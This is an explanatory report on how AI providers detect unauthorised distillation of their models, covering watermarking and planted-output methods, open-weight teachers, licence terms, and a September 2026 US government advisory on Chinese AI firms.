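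*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on such attacks as showing that rewriting can remove the signal while keeping the knowledge the distiller wanted. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on watermarks against a well-resourced lab. But rewriting costs money, and a weaker model may introduce mistakes when it paraphrases a long proof or a program.

An inherited watermark can also implicate the wrong party. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a student model that has learned its teacher's watermark to forge that watermark in new text.

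### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

An ordinary green list gives every green token the same bonus, including words that nobody would use in the context. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, direct the bonus towards tokens that a student is likely to pick up. They run a small stand-in for the unknown student, called a proxy, beside the teacher. If the proxy gives token t the probability q, and gives all green tokens together the probability L, the adjustment to t is

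q × (1 − L) if t is green, and −q × L if it is not.

Suppose L is 0.5. If the proxy gives the green word "therefore" a probability of 40%, that word gets +0.20. A red "so" at 30% gets −0.15, and an odd green word at 0.1% gets only +0.0005. The provider multiplies these values by a strength it chooses. As a result, nearly all of the signal is in words the student would plausibly write, and strange words stay rare.

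To test a suspect, the examiner measures g, the average share of green tokens over n different contexts, and calculates p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²). With γ = 0.5, n = 10,000 and g = 0.52, p is about 1 in 3,000. This formula is cautious, since the z-score would give a smaller p-value for the same data.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 students that had learned from marked replies and 100 clean students that had not. They tested the hardest realistic case, in which the examiner sees only text, lacks the distiller's training data and has guessed the wrong kind of student for the proxy. With the threshold set so that no clean student crossed it, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the ordinary green list detected 24%. Because the trial had only 100 clean students, the actual false positive rate at that threshold could be as high as about 3%.

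Marking replies at that strength made the teacher much less accurate. It solved only 67% of a set of school mathematics problems, while another team, testing the same teacher unmarked under somewhat different conditions, found that it solved about 89%. No provider could sell the weakened version to honest customers. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the replies they send to suspected distillers, and US agencies have also advised altering suspects' replies. But a provider then has to recognise the suspects first, and any customer it wrongly flags gets worse answers without being told, which is what Anthropic had to apologise for with Fable 5. Distillers also collect unmarked replies before the provider notices them, and these dilute the marked replies in the training data.

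### Planted outputs

A provider can also plant specific answers, which are much simpler than a statistical pattern. It might always give a minor character in an invented story the same unusual surname, or answer a certain nonsense phrase with the same number. Later, the provider asks the suspected model for the surname or the number.

A provider can easily control the false positive rate by drawing the planted answer at random. If it picks one number out of 10,000, a model that wasn't trained on the provider's outputs has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching it in one guess, however the model produces that guess. Twenty guesses raise the chance to at most 1 in 500. With two independently drawn answers and one guess at each, the chance of matching both is 1 in 100 million. An answer chosen because it seems funny or natural doesn't give this protection, because an unrelated model may be likely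 to produce it too.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind. They used a second model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces and insert a "trigger = target" pair into 10% of them. They then trained three student models on the traces and asked each one questions containing the trigger.

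Five questions were enough to detect the plant in 100%, 98% and 55% of trials, depending on the student. With twenty questions, the lowest figure rose to 99%. Students trained on clean traces produced no false positives at five questions, and at twenty only one of the three did, in 2% of trials. None of the statistical watermarks did nearly as well with so few queries. An outsider could run the check on a closed commercial model for at most a few dollars.

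The rewriting did not seem to harm the teacher, whose accuracy rose from 89% to 91%. But this result makes the method look better than it is, because the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model and the rewriter, OpenAI's far larger gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company that sells the strongest model available has no stronger one to do the rewriting, and running a second model over every reply would add to its costs.

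Ma and colleagues also tried three ways of removing the plants: deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, paraphrasing the traces, and using a distillation method designed to scrub statistical watermarks. The plants remained detectable after each one, and each made the student models worse at mathematics. Paraphrasing made detection easier, perhaps because the paraphraser kept the odd fact and stated it in several ways. This is the best evidence so far that a signal can survive rewriting, but the researchers simulated a distiller who didn't know what to look for. A lab that knew providers were planting rare equations could search its data for statements that recur across unrelated problems.

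Planted outputs also put false or pointless statements into text that people read. An invented surname does little damage, but an invented drug dose could injure someone. Providers that hide their models' reasoning could plant statements only in the hidden traces, where honest customers would never see them. But a student model trained only on visible answers would learn nothing from these statements, and the provider would have to make sure that they didn't disturb its own model's later reasoning.

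### Marks in how a model interacts

Yang and colleagues used conversational habits as watermarks. They gave the teacher model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, hidden instructions to end its answers with a question about the user's purpose. In one variant it did so for about 20% of prompts, and in another it included a remark such as "in practice, this works best when" in its answers to the same 20%. The researchers trained 63 student models from three model families and had another model judge whether each answer showed the habit.

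Students readily picked up the habit of asking questions. When the teacher asked a question in 91% of its answers, students from the three families did so in 81%, 74% and 41% of theirs, compared with less than 2% for students of an unmarked teacher. With the 20% version, the rates were 16%, 32% and 16% in the same families. Twenty volunteers who chatted with marked and unmarked versions rated them within about a fifth of a point of each other on a five-point scale, so a mild version seems to make little difference to honest users.

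This mark lacks the main advantage of the others, a secret key. Plenty of chatbots ask follow-up questions because their developers want them to. The 2% baseline comes from small students trained on one teacher's unmarked answers, and a commercial chatbot could ask questions far more often without having been trained on another model's answers. A provider could add a key by drawing up a secret random list of subjects and having its model ask questions only on those. If ten out of twenty subjects were on the list, an unrelated model that asked questions on ten of the twenty would match the list by chance about once in 185,000 times. This would work only if students learned which subjects called for a question, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

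Their paraphrasing test was also easier to pass than a distiller's rewriting would be. They paraphrased the users' prompts before sending them to the teacher, but a distiller would rewrite the teacher's replies, and might remove the mark with a one-line instruction telling the rewriting model to delete any closing question.

### Claude's watermark

A provider that marks every customer's text needs a method that doesn't reduce quality. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced one based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The watermark doesn't change the next word's probabilities, only how the model draws from them. The key and the last few words determine each draw, instead of an ordinary random number generator. Anthropic says its tests found no effect on quality, and that it adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark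 AI-generated content. The announcement doesn't mention using the watermark to test rivals' models.

The watermark is sparser in factual passages and code, where the model has less choice of words. This makes distillation harder to detect, because coding is one of the skills that the accused labs wanted most. By early December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covered all of the company's recent models, including those it sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On six of the older ones, it may fail when a customer changes the sampling settings, so a distiller could use those models to avoid it. One such setting is temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable words.

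The watermark can't settle the dispute over K3, because any Fable 5 replies used to train K3 were almost certainly unmarked. Moonshot released K3's weights in July, and in mid-August Anthropic was still working to add the watermark to models it had launched before 2 August, including Fable 5.

The mark also carries no information about the customer. If a future model matched Claude's key, that would be evidence that it was trained on Claude's text, but the text could have come from the developer's own accounts, a reseller, a public dataset or ordinary web pages. Web pages will matter more every month, because Claude now marks nearly everything it writes, people post much of it online, and any developer who collects web pages will train on some of it. A faint match will eventually be normal even for models whose developers never set out to copy Claude. The key's guaranteed false positive rate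 applies only to models that were never trained on marked text, which may soon be rare.

A provider could solve this by using a separate key to watermark its replies to suspected accounts. A match with that key would point to those replies, unless somebody had published them. But the key would also let the provider tell which group of customers a text came from, and Anthropic has promised that nobody can trace its watermark to a person or organisation.

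### Watermark basins

Watermarks that don't change the teacher's word probabilities are harder to detect in a student model by counting tokens, especially when the teacher nearly always writes its most probable word, because the watermark key then has little effect on the text. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study published in October, describes a way to detect these watermarks using only the suspect model's text.

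The examiner has the teacher answer a set of prompts under its real key, then under 999 decoy keys never used for customers. For each key, the examiner calculates the direction in which a small, clean model's weights would have to change to make the teacher's answers more probable. The suspect's own answers give another direction. Most of these directions look alike because all of the text is about mathematics, so the examiner removes whatever 43 ordinary public models have in common. The examiner then checks which key's direction is closest to the suspect's.

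If the suspect never learned from the teacher, the real key is just one of 1,000 random keys and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000.

Chen and Du's p-value has the same form but relies on the assumption that an innocent model would resemble their comparison models. Testing with decoy keys doesn't require that assumption, because the provider draws the decoys exactly as it drew the real key. It also takes less computing time. Building the set of 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, and testing each new suspect model takes less than two.

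Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 student models of 24 types, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The text-only test from 2024 detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. Most of the missed students had failed to learn the mathematics.

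The guarantee about false positives holds only on average across all the keys a provider might have drawn, so the key it actually drew may have a higher rate. When the researchers set the threshold at 5%, the typical key flagged innocent models 4.3% of the time, but one key in ten did so at least 9.9% of the time, and the worst did so 26% of the time. Some of that spread is due to chance in a small sample. A provider should still test its key on many innocent models before accusing anyone, and tell the court the results.

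The test depends heavily on how much of the training data carried the watermark. With the three-token watermark and a false positive rate of 1%, it performed no better than chance when 10% or less of the data was marked, and its detection rate passed 90% only when 75% was marked. Detection also depends on the subject of the examiner's questions. Student models trained on one collection of mathematics problems were detected 83% of the time when tested on that collection, 10% on simpler school problems and 4% on code.

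Changes made after distillation matter even more for a commercial model. Reinforcement learning barely affected detection. At the same 1% rate, the test still caught at least 93% of the students, though each group had only 10 to 20. Compressing the models had little effect unless it also ruined them. But after further ordinary fine-tuning on clean reasoning text, detection from text fell to 1%. A distiller could do this without knowing about the watermark, and the extra training made the students slightly better at mathematics.

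The trace was still in the weights, because the researchers detected 95% of the students when they used the older test with full access and fed each student the replies it had trained on. Chang and colleagues call this test idealised because an outside examiner wouldn't have those replies. A provider that had linked the right accounts would have them in its logs. Ordinary further training may therefore not hide much from a provider with good records if the suspect is an open-weight model, such as a Kimi or DeepSeek model, but it could hide nearly everything if the model is closed.

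### How the methods compare

| Method | Access the tester needs | Cost to honest users | Replies rewritten before training | Small share of marked data | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Sander and colleagues) | weights or text | depends on strength | can remove it | detected at 1% if the provider kept the replies, otherwise at 5% with weights or 10% with text | weaker, still detected with weights |
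| Fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues) | weights or text | large at the strength tested | not reported | weakens steadily | not reported |
| Planted pairs (Ma and colleagues) | 5 to 20 questions | odd statements in traces | still detected | detected at 10% | not reported |
| Habits (Yang and colleagues) | several hundred questions | none that 20 people noticed | not tested | detected at about 20% | not reported |
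| Watermark basins (Chang and colleagues) | about 1,900 questions | none expected | mostly hidden in text | fails at 10% | survives reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning |

A developer that trains on outputs from several teacher models dilutes each one's watermark. If 50,000 of a developer's million fine-tuning examples are watermarked text from Claude, that text makes up 5% of the set. If the laboratory results hold in practice, an examiner with the trained model's weights could detect Claude's watermark at that level. An examiner with only the model's text could probably do so only if the provider had kept the replies that the developer trained on. Other teachers' watermarks wouldn't confuse the test, because each has its own key and looks like ordinary text to anyone testing for a different one.

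Planted pairs look like the strongest option against a closed model, and a statistical watermark the strongest against an open-weight one. But all of these experiments used students far smaller than a commercial model, and none gave them the months of training that such a model gets. None of the marks would help much against a lab that used the teacher only as a grader.

### Why nobody has shown a match

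No provider appears to have published a watermark match against a commercial rival. In the disputes described so far, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI argued mainly from their logs, and Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that parties to such disputes lacked statistically grounded methods to support their claims. This is partly because Claude's watermark is only a few months old. Google has had more time, since it had tried SynthID-Text on some of Gemini's traffic by 2024, but it has named no company in its own report of distillation.

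A provider may also have run tests that found no match and left them unpublished. If it checked 50 models that were not trained on its outputs, at a false positive rate of 1%, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one match, and publishing only that match would be badly misleading. A provider that publishes a match should therefore report how many models and keys it tried.

A provider can publish its watermarking method with little risk because the security depends on keeping the key secret. With the key, distillers could rewrite replies until the count of marked tokens looked normal, and anyone could write text carrying the provider's mark to frame a rival. For Claude, publishing the key would also defeat the watermark's main purpose of identifying AI-written text. Even a public detector helps distillers, who could keep paraphrasing until it stopped finding the mark. Anthropic has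 so far limited its detector to groups such as regulators, independent researchers and the media, plus some businesses that must check their own output.

Planted pairs are easier to reveal. A provider with 100 of them could publish ten, let everyone try them on the suspected model and keep the other 90 for later. Within days, the rival could train a closed model to stop reproducing those ten, but it couldn't change copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

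A provider could do something similar with keys by replacing them every few months and revealing an old one once a suspected model was public. It would publish a cryptographic hash of each key in advance, which is a short code that anyone can calculate from the key but nobody can turn back into it. Outsiders could then check that the provider had committed to the revealed key before the suspected model existed, rather than searching afterward for a key that happened to fit.

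Alternatively, the provider could give an independent examiner 1,000 sets of watermarked text without saying which one used the real key. If the examiner ranked the real set first, the result would be hard to dismiss. The examiner would still have to trust that the provider had produced every set in the same way, since a dishonest provider could make the real set resemble the suspect's text. The simple green-list count is weaker, but it avoids this problem because it needs only the key and the suspect's text.

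## Open-weight teachers run on a company's own computers

A provider can keep logs and add watermarks when every request to its model passes through its servers. But a company can download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and train a student on its replies without the developer's knowledge.

### DeepSeek's own students

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the project, explains how the company made them. DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on the same 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems. DeepSeek had its own model attempt each problem several times, kept the correct solutions and threw out those that were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing and translation,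 and some came from data DeepSeek had used to train V3.

DeepSeek (2025) rated its two largest students level with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that the students did better than small models trained directly with the same kind of reinforcement learning. Because the original Qwen and Llama models and the finished students are all public, outsiders can measure the gain themselves, which they can't do in the disputes over Claude and ChatGPT.

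The fine-tuning data was cheap to create. DeepSeek says it took 5,000 of the R1 project's 147,000 chip-hours and estimates the cost at $10,000. The 512 chips DeepSeek used to train R1 could do that work in about ten hours.

A rival could have bought similar data through DeepSeek's API for a similar price. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. At the launch price of $2.19 per million tokens, they would have cost about $9,400. Even a rival that threw away three answers out of four would have paid less than $40,000. But DeepSeek would have had a record of more than 800,000 exchanges, over five times as many as Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek. If the rival had run R1 on its own chips, DeepSeek would have had no record.

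### What would remain if the company kept quiet

DeepSeek distilled its own model, so no other company had account records, payments, network traffic or logs that could have revealed the project. If DeepSeek had said nothing, outsiders would have seen six good small models with no explanation. Any company that downloaded R1 could have done the same, and DeepSeek would have known no more about it than anyone else.

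The site that hosts the weights might have a record of the download, but this would only show that a company had access to the model, and anyone can access a public model. The US agencies' September advisory lists an open-weight OpenAI model among those that Chinese companies distilled, although OpenAI can't log requests to a downloaded copy.

Documents would be the best remaining evidence. A training script may include the teacher's name, and a folder of 800,000 stored solutions would be hard to explain without distillation. Investigators would need a search, a leak or a former employee willing to talk to find either one.

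The computing is much harder to notice. Generating the data took about 3% of the chip-hours in the R1 project, and generating training examples uses chips in the same way as answering customers. Newer teachers need more equipment. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a company would need at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Most serious AI companies could still meet that requirement, though most hobbyists couldn't.

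The student's behaviour might also reveal the distillation. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included some on "self-cognition", meaning answers about the model itself, and a student trained on them might well identify itself as a DeepSeek model. But a company that wanted to hide this would delete those examples before training.

A company that doesn't want to run the teacher itself can pay a hosting company, which will have records, but these may be scattered across many hosts. When Moonshot released K3's weights, the routing service OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An investigator would have to ask each provider, and most would have no reason to look for distillation.

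### Testing a suspect against a public teacher

Public weights make an examiner's work easier in some ways. The test by Rawat and colleagues needs the teacher's reasoning traces. Those of Claude and GPT are hidden, so an outsider has to get them from the accuser, but anyone who runs R1 can see its traces in full. The examiner can also measure how often a test makes mistakes by training some student models on the teacher's replies and others on different text. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the work.

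If the teacher is public, outsiders can also examine a closed student by running DistillTrace on its ordinary answers. In this test, Huang and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities to score the suspect's text, so only the provider can run it when the teacher is closed. The examiner has to ask about the right subjects, since Huang and colleagues expect a teacher's habits to be weaker on tasks unrelated to the distillation. A provider can check its logs to see what a distiller asked for, but the examiner has to guess when the teacher was self-hosted.

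Comparing the two models' weights directly is of limited use, because a distilled student may share no weights with its teacher. Huang and colleagues point out that existing fingerprinting methods mostly recognise models made by modifying another model's weights. Their own weight-based method, AttnPrint, has the same limit. It records how strongly a model's words draw on different parts of an image and keeps only the broad pattern, which fine-tuning tends not to change. AttnPrint recognised modified copies after five kinds of alteration, but the researchers had to build another method, DistillTrace, to detect distillation.

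Everyone else can run the teacher too, which helps a distiller avoid detection. The distiller can try the published tests on its own student before release and keep training it until the results no longer suggest distillation. It can also switch off a watermark that the developer's software adds as the model writes, because that software is separate from the weights. The developer could instead build the watermark into the weights by training the model on watermarked text, but anyone who downloads the model can weaken the watermark with further training.

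A distiller could fine-tune a private copy of R1 to write differently, generate the training data and delete the copy. An examiner would then have only a related model to test, not the real teacher. DeepSeek created a similar situation without meaning to hide anything, because its own students' reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1 that it did not release. SCOUT, the grammar-based test by Jang and colleagues, still identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models descended from two of those students. R1 had trained on the same 800,000 examples as the students, which probably helped.

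A match is also weaker evidence when the teacher is public. Thousands of people run R1 and post what it writes, so a developer's model can pick up R1's habits from web pages or shared datasets. When a provider has logs, the best way to rule this out is to check for exchanges that only the suspect received, but an examiner has no list of such exchanges for R1. The cases where detection worked with R1 were also easier than a real investigation would be, because the students' developers had openly named their teacher. A developer who had prepared for the tests would be harder to catch.

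### What the licences require

Much of this training counts as authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, provided the licence is permissive. The Forum notes that authorised distillers may have access to the teacher's internal probabilities. A company that runs an open-weight teacher can therefore use the original method of Hinton and colleagues, which trains the student on those probabilities. They contain far more information about each word than the text alone.

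DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that allows almost any use, and told developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, wasn't sure that DeepSeek could apply the same licence to the two student models built on Llama, because Llama has its own licence.

Moonshot added a condition to Kimi K2's licence, which *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) quotes. Any product that uses the model or "derivative works" of it must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. K3's licence is stricter for companies that sell access to hosted models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, according to Willison.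 MiniMax goes further with M2.7, requiring its written permission and a notice reading "Built with MiniMax M2.7" for any commercial use, according to BestHub, a Chinese technology site.

Among other leading models, the research group Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4 as restricted. These labels are only a rough guide, because Epoch AI also lists Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted, although BestHub reports that it has a naming condition like K2's.

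It is unclear whether Moonshot's naming condition covers distillation. A fine-tuned version of Kimi is fairly plainly a derivative work. But a separate model trained on Kimi's text contains none of Kimi's weights, and if nobody owns the copyright in that text, it is hard to see what the model would legally be derived from. Moonshot would also have to find out about the training. It can often estimate a company's revenue from public sources, but it can't use them to tell which model wrote the company's training data.

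### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Soon after, users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, and Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Cursor had taken Kimi's weights as a base model and trained them further, which is not distillation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

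The case still shows how much outsiders can miss. Composer 2 was a serious product, scoring 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Reuse of a base model should be easier to detect than distillation, because the new model contains altered versions of the old weights. But outsiders couldn't inspect Composer 2's weights, and they learned about Kimi only because someone had left its name where users could find it. Fireworks at least had records of the work. If Cursor had instead run Kimi on its own computers and trained an unrelated model on the replies, no other company would have had such records, and Kimi's name probably wouldn't have appeared in the product.

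### How far open teachers lag behind closed ones

The size of this blind spot depends on how good the best open-weight teachers are. If they matched the best closed models, a company could distil the most advanced skills available without sending any requests to a provider. It would have to use a closed model to get those skills, and risk leaving evidence in the provider's logs, if open-weight teachers were years behind.

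Several groups have estimated the lag. The July figure in the table comes from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the others come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Date of estimate | Skills compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | general | 4 months |
| July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
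| September 2026 | judging furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show that the lag is growing, because the later ones cover narrower skills. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from between 6 and 10 months. The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that the lag is almost twice as long on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. However, according to the post, some private testers may have used hosting companies that ran the open models badly. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag for now.

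A recent ranking also suggests a substantial gap between open-weight and closed models. *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese version of Artificial Analysis' comparison page, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 46 in November on the firm's index of nine tests. The firm gave Claude Fable 5.2, the top closed model, 65. The next open-weight model on the page, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 33, so the quality of the best open teacher currently depends heavily on what one company, Kimi's developer Moonshot, publishes.

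A lag of half a year means that providers' logs can help detect copying of only the most recent advances. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. From June, a company that wanted training data of roughly that quality could generate it on its own computers. An older open model may be good enough for grading answers or sorting data.

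Open-weight models can also pass on what they learned from closed ones. If K3 did learn from Claude, a company that trains on K3's replies indirectly gets some of Claude's skills. Anthropic might find Moonshot's requests in its logs, but it could not tell from them how many other developers had benefited.

The blind spot could shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that Western developers increasingly use each new Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek model as a teacher or a base. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to advanced models, though they had announced no final policy. Copies already downloaded would keep working, but if nobody else released a better model, the best open teacher would fall about a month further behind every month.

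## The US government advisory of September 2026 and evidence kept secret

When no provider has logs of distillation, investigators depend on documents, leaks and employees. Intelligence agencies are better placed than companies to obtain such evidence. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies were the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Their joint advisory, AA26-251A, names many teacher and student models but gives outsiders little evidence they can check.

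### What the agencies alleged

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The table lists the main allegations. The details about Z.ai come from Pogorelec's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period alleged | Some of the teachers listed | What they allegedly helped to train |
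|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | Claude Opus, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
| StepFun | late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | reasoning abilities |

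These are claims that outputs were used for training, which providers can seldom establish from their logs. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no sample prompts, account details, request dates or tests of the finished models.

The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and said the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicated this. A large campaign is good evidence that a company wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much the company's models improved. Earlier statements were more cautious. In an April memo, Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, CNAS argued that distillation helped China remain "an even faster follower", which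 could be true even if Chinese developers did most of the work themselves.

Anyone can examine the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already disclosed in its V3 paper that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The distilled data may not have cost much. Epoch AI estimated R1's fine-tuning set at 6.4 billion tokens. At $60 per million tokens, the launch price of o1's output, a set that size would have cost $384,000, about 7% of $5.6 million. The agencies may have meant what American companies spent developing the teacher models, which is far more, but they gave no figure.

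Outsiders could also test the claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o's outputs. Moonshot published the weights of both K2 and its base model, GPT-4o had no hidden reasoning traces, and many of its replies are in public datasets. They could measure whether K2 predicts those replies better than its base model does. But the method of Rawat and colleagues worked badly on final answers without reasoning, and a better prediction score might only mean that Moonshot had used one of the public datasets.

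### What "likely" awareness means

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This judgement is hedged even if the agencies used "likely" as US intelligence analysts normally do, for a probability between 55% and 80%.

Awareness is also a weak charge because, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out, it is not the same as directing the distillation. OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek were world news in January 2025, so Chinese officials have certainly long known of the allegation. To know that it was true, they would have needed information from the companies or from their own monitoring. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies presented their judgement about awareness as an inference and documented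 nothing.

The claim nevertheless became stronger as others repeated it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. This is a stronger claim than saying that officials were aware of the practice, because encouragement requires them to have done something.

### Dates that don't fit

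The agencies said DeepSeek had used twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, when most of the twelve did not yet exist.

| Listed teacher | Public release | Available before R1's release | Available before August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes | yes |
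| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | no | no |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no |

The other two are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025. At least nine of the twelve therefore came out too late to have helped with the original R1 or V3.

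The agencies may have meant later versions, but that would explain only part of the list. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, so Claude 3.7 could have contributed to either update. GPT-5 came out after the last version of R1, so it could only have contributed to later members of the V3 family, such as V3.1 in late August or V3.2 in December. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, the same day as an experimental version of V3.2, so it could only have contributed to the December release. If the agencies meant that release, the campaign lasted until late 2025, not mid-2025. They also described R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests they meant the original version.

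More importantly, the agencies' list for DeepSeek omits o1 and every version of Claude that Anthropic sold in 2024. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning from its models before R1's release, when o1 was OpenAI's main reasoning model, and the tests by Rawat and colleagues also pointed to o1. The only listed models that DeepSeek could certainly have used for the original R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither writes the long reasoning traces that made R1 famous.

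MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies said the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. This discrepancy is easy to explain if the agencies meant M2.1, which MiniMax released in December.

The most likely explanation is careless drafting. Someone may have combined records from a long period under a heading meant for a shorter one. The records could still be accurate, and DeepSeek may well have collected replies from all twelve models at some point. But the list adds almost nothing to the case that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to make R1, which shook markets in January 2025.

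### Where the lists may have come from

Moonshot's list has 18 entries, some of them duplicates. "Nano Banana" is Google's nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the agencies also list under its proper name. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched on. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and GPT-3, although OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models in January 2024.

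A provider's engineers would be unlikely to describe their own models this way, but services that sell access to many models often list a model's reasoning mode separately and use nicknames that customers will recognise. According to SecureWorld, the agencies described central software that the Chinese companies use to route requests among many models and providers. A settings file from such software, or a reseller's menu, would look much like this list.

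This is a guess, but it would explain how an open-weight model got onto the list even though OpenAI can't see who runs it. It would also weaken the accusation, because a settings file only lists the models employees could use. An engineer who adds 18 models to a menu may use four of them for training data, six for benchmarking and the rest not at all.

The agencies could instead have learned about gpt-oss-20b from a hosting company's logs, an informant or Moonshot's internal documents. In any case, the model doesn't belong on a list of malicious distillation. OpenAI released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits training on its outputs, so the Frontier Model Forum would class that training as authorised.

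### Advice to providers

The agencies recommended three kinds of countermeasure. The first was better detection, which included comparing what each subscriber pays with how much they use and watching for new accounts that reach their limits immediately. These signals fit the agencies' description of companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. SecureWorld reports that the agencies singled out StepFun for pooling employees' accounts and balancing traffic among them. Honest customers can look similar, such as a programmer who subscribes just before a deadline and reaches the limit on the first day.

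Second, the agencies recommended that providers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Providers could give less detailed reasoning, vary the style or use a different but correct route to the answer. The agencies advised them to tell safety researchers about such changes but not suspects, who could switch to another account if they knew. The Next Web objected that wrongly flagged customers would get the worse answers too.

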